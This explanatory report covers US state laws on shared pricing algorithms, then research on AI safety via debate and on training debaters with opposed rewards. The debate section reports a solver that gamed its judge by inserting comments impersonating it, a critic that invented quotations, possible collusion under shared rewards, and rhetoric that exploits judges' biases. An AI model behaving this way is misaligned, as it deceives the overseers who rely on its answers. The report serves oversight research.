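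### State laws on shared pricing algorithms

Four states have passed laws of their own, and they draw the line in different places.

New York's law, in force since December 15, 2025, covers only rental housing. It forbids landlords from setting rents or other lease terms on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function", which broadly means collecting data from several landlords, analysing it and recommending terms. Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) explains that the law treats this as an unlawful agreement if the landlord acts knowingly or recklessly. A prosecutor therefore doesn't have to prove that landlords met and agreed on rents. The law also applies to companies that run such software for landlords.

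California's law has applied to all industries since January 1, 2026. It forbids using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, and coercing anyone to adopt the price such an algorithm recommends. Competitors that each freely follow the same program's advice may therefore avoid liability unless someone can prove an agreement.

Connecticut's law, like New York's, applies to rents. The maximum penalties are $100,000 for a person and $1 million for a corporation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut passes state antitrust statute* (2026). New Jersey's governor signed the fourth law on July 20, 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. It bars landlords from using an algorithm or an outside coordinator to perform a coordinating function, according to DLA Piper's *From rent to retail* (2026).

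Several cities, including San Francisco, Philadelphia, Minneapolis and Seattle, have also restricted the software. In Congress, a bill from Senator Amy Klobuchar would presume an illegal agreement whenever companies share competitively sensitive information through a pricing algorithm. The bill was with a Senate committee in January 2026, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted* (2026).

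These rules all target a shared tool, shared data or an agreement, so none clearly covers separate programs that read public prices and punish one another's price cuts. Clark and Ershov point out that most countries' competition laws don't forbid this either, because they target communication between firms. They suggest testing pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flagging any that respond to a competitor's price cut in a way that keeps prices high. They also note that a program's pricing rule, unlike a manager's, is written in its code. That is true of a simple program, but nobody can read a language model's pricing rule from its weights, so regulators would have to rely on the simulations. Regulators would also need to distinguish retaliation from healthy competition, since a firm that matches a price cut may just be trying to keep its customers.

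### Whether shared tools also lower costs

Firms have legitimate reasons to buy the same software. Harrington argues that in markets like petrol, where prices change several times a day, an outside developer may well find a better pricing rule than the firms already use. Better forecasts could also leave landlords with fewer empty apartments. Vague laws might discourage firms from using helpful tools as well as harmful ones. Terziev and Gulker (2026) object in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* that the new state laws are fragmented and leave platforms and their users unsure what is legal.

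In the quantity example, suppose a shared tool lowers both firms' unit costs but also leads each to put a weight of one third on the other's profit. Customers then pay less than before only if the tool saves more than about 3.3 a unit, a third of the original margin. If the tool leads the firms to value both profits equally, it has to save more than 10 a unit. If the firms could have the same tool without the shared interest, any saving would lower the price, and a saving of 3.3 would lower it by about 2.2.

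*Algorithmic Rental Pricing is an Affordable Housing Solution* (Mason, 2026) makes a different objection, that high rents come from a housing shortage rather than from software. A shortage may well explain most of the rent that people pay, but software could still raise rents further, and renters would have fewer alternatives because of the shortage.

The dispute over costs therefore depends on whether a tool needs competitors' current data to be useful. The RealPage settlement is based on the assumption that it mostly doesn't, and lets competing landlords keep using the same software. As an exception, if an owner's building has less than two years of records and the owner has no comparable building, RealPage may fill the gap with another owner's confidential data. That data must come from a different metropolitan area, and RealPage may not use the same data for two competing owners in one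 area. A small landlord can thus get a usable forecast without learning anything about nearby competitors.

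## Debate between AI systems with opposed rewards

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using conflict between AI systems to protect people. Developers often train AI systems by having people judge their answers, but some answers are too hard for a person to judge alone. In a debate, two systems argue before a judge, who picks a winner. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

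### One exchange, step by step

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, so Bali leads again. The debate continues until one side has no reply that it thinks would change the judge's mind.

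Alice can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali is better than Alaska. This rule keeps debates short, because the judge only has to follow the one line of argument that each debater considers strongest, rather than compare every feature of every destination.

In theory, this method can settle questions far too large for the judge to work through alone. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and gives a separate count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

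Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. An AI judge that saw six random pixels of an image named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The researchers then had an honest program and a lying one each claim a digit and take turns revealing pixels. The judge chose the honest program's digit for 88.9% of images, even though the lying program could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed.

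### Why the rewards are opposed

In a debate, the developer can't recognise the truth well enough to reward it directly and can only base rewards on what the judge believes. It therefore matters how the developer divides the reward between the two systems.

Suppose the first system gives a convincing but false answer. The judge will accept it with probability 0.9 if the second system supports it, and 0.3 if the second system exposes the flaw. The table shows the second system's expected reward for each choice, both when the two systems each earn 1 if the judge accepts the answer and when the second system instead earns 1 if the judge rejects it.

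| Second system's choice | Its reward if shared | Its reward if opposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Supports the false answer** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Exposes the flaw** | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Two AI systems that share a reward both gain by supporting the same falsehood. If their rewards are opposed, the second system exposes the falsehood, and the first has an expected reward of only 0.3. The first system does better by telling the truth if a true answer would survive criticism with probability 0.8.

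Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both systems for honesty, but nobody has an independent measure of honesty to base the reward on, and the systems could collude by telling lies that fit together. Opposed rewards remove the incentive to collude, even if the systems debate repeatedly, because no arrangement between two debaters can leave both better off. Sellers, by contrast, can keep prices high because each gains from the other's restraint. The debaters could share an interest again only by changing the game, for example by hacking the scoring program so that both always win.

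In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so opposed rewards don't force either of them to lie. Many later experiments assign one debater the wrong answer to defend, which makes it easier to test whether the judge can find the truth but gives that debater a reason to mislead.

### When the truth might lose

The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If false answers withstood criticism more often than true ones, the same rewards would teach the systems to lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives the assumption some support, since models argued better for positions they already held. But the questions were subjective and had no known right answers, so the study could not test whether models argue better for true answers.

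Honest debaters may also need too much computing power. To say which of Alice's counts is wrong, Bob has to know the right ones, and finding them could be impractical for a large enough range. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest system can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if its dishonest opponent has vastly more.

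A harder problem arises when neither side can find the flaw. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime and supports this with a thousand smaller claims, each that the number has no factor in a certain range. If the number isn't prime, at least one of these claims is false. A standard test can quickly show Bob that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. He knows that Alice is wrong but can't point to the false claim.

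*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a different game for such cases. Bob estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true, and Alice picks one to examine further. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, and the theory shows that under certain conditions Alice can't gain by hiding it.

Training systems to play this game may be difficult. Guan and Hou (2026) tried it in *When Debate Fails* with language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The estimates didn't reliably improve, and the model in Alice's role often split claims into largely unrelated parts. The debates were also too shallow to test for hidden flaws, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether larger models could learn the game.

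### Debate compared with a single adviser

Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, a system that argues for one answer with no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which debates of one or two turns didn't significantly help people answer questions about a story. Longer debates did better than a single adviser when only the debaters could read the story. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker AI judges in this setting.

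These comparisons made debate look better than it was, for two reasons. A debater could help just by quoting the story hidden from the judge, and debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read everything. The advisers also had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the evidence. An adviser free to choose its answer would probably have misled the judge less often.

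Recent experiments with people still favour debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with a single adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, then read an exchange and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, only somewhat better than chance, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. Groups that weighted their votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

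AI judges benefited less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. In most other tests with AI judges, debate brought no comparable gain.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looks for conditions that predict when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a copy of it acted as a critic. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The scores below give equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

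| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score compared with a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs of models. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement over the critic's first response. The critic could agree with the solution, and both systems could win, so the benefit seems to have come more from a second opinion than from strictly opposed interests.

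In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two models to find the truth together. They compared this with debate on 620 difficult questions on which the models initially disagreed and one was right. In debate, each model had to keep defending its first answer, whereas in the collaborative version the models looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their minds.

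| What the weak AI judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who never saw each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| A collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

Debate did worse than independent advice, so here the conflict itself seems to have confused the judge. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than collaboration. But collaboration worked because the judge trusted the models. The two models agreed at least 96% of the time, and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers assumed the models were broadly honest and didn't train them. If developers rewarded both models for persuading the judge, they would recreate the shared reward in the first table.

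### Rhetoric that works on judges

Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some versions, one side used professional jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgment. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

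The researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average attempt might be less effective, but a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked. A more serious limitation is that the opponent's speeches stayed the same, so the opponent could never point out the trick. The experiment therefore shows that people are vulnerable to rhetoric in a debate, but not how well a good opponent could protect them.

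### Training systems to win debates

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, but in most experiments researchers only instruct models to debate, without training them to do it. An early exception is *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), in which Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model by having it debate copies of itself. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Training single advisers to be more persuasive produced no such gain.

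Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) provide the best current evidence in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a language model to solve competition maths problems, with a weaker model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward *r* was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic received 1 − *r*. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

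Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak (74.7% instead of 72.6%) and stayed near it. Training directly on the right answers gave 77.3%. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without the right answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

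But the critic also learned ways to win that didn't make its criticism more accurate. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. With a weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. The solver's accuracy still held up better than it did without a critic, so debate can improve answers even when much of the criticism is bad.

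It is unclear how much of this benefit comes from training the critic to oppose the solver. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and criticisms and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the most damaging criticisms had no measurable further effect. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a fixed critic was no better than none. Arcadia's main test used only 28 questions and far less optimisation, so it may have missed a benefit of training the critic that appears only after the solver has learned a fixed critic's weaknesses.

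### Opponents that share a model

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the solver and critic were the same model with different prompts. Their rewards always added up to 1, so sharing them would have given the model nothing to learn from, as in ordinary Pong. Training worked because it credited each response only with its own role's reward.

This was enough to make the two roles behave as opponents. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. The reward had overridden the instruction, because conceding raised the solver's reward and lowered the critic's.

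Instructions alone produce weaker opposition. Carro and colleagues used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 without further training, and required each to keep to a consistent position because they expected the copies would otherwise drift towards the same view and express it in different words. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also acknowledges that its simple form of debate assumes both systems will genuinely oppose each other.

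Using two copies of the same model can also limit debate, even when both are trying to win. If the copies share a blind spot, the critic may miss the errors that the solver makes. Opposed rewards encourage the critic to look for a flaw but don't guarantee that it can find one. Separate models might have different blind spots, but training two would double the memory needed for their weights.

These results also do not show what would happen if a model already had a hidden goal that both copies acted to protect. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, and in some runs also told the critic to mislead the judge. Training made the solver stop following its instruction and solve the problems correctly. They call this a relatively mild test because a learned goal may be harder to remove than one in the prompt.
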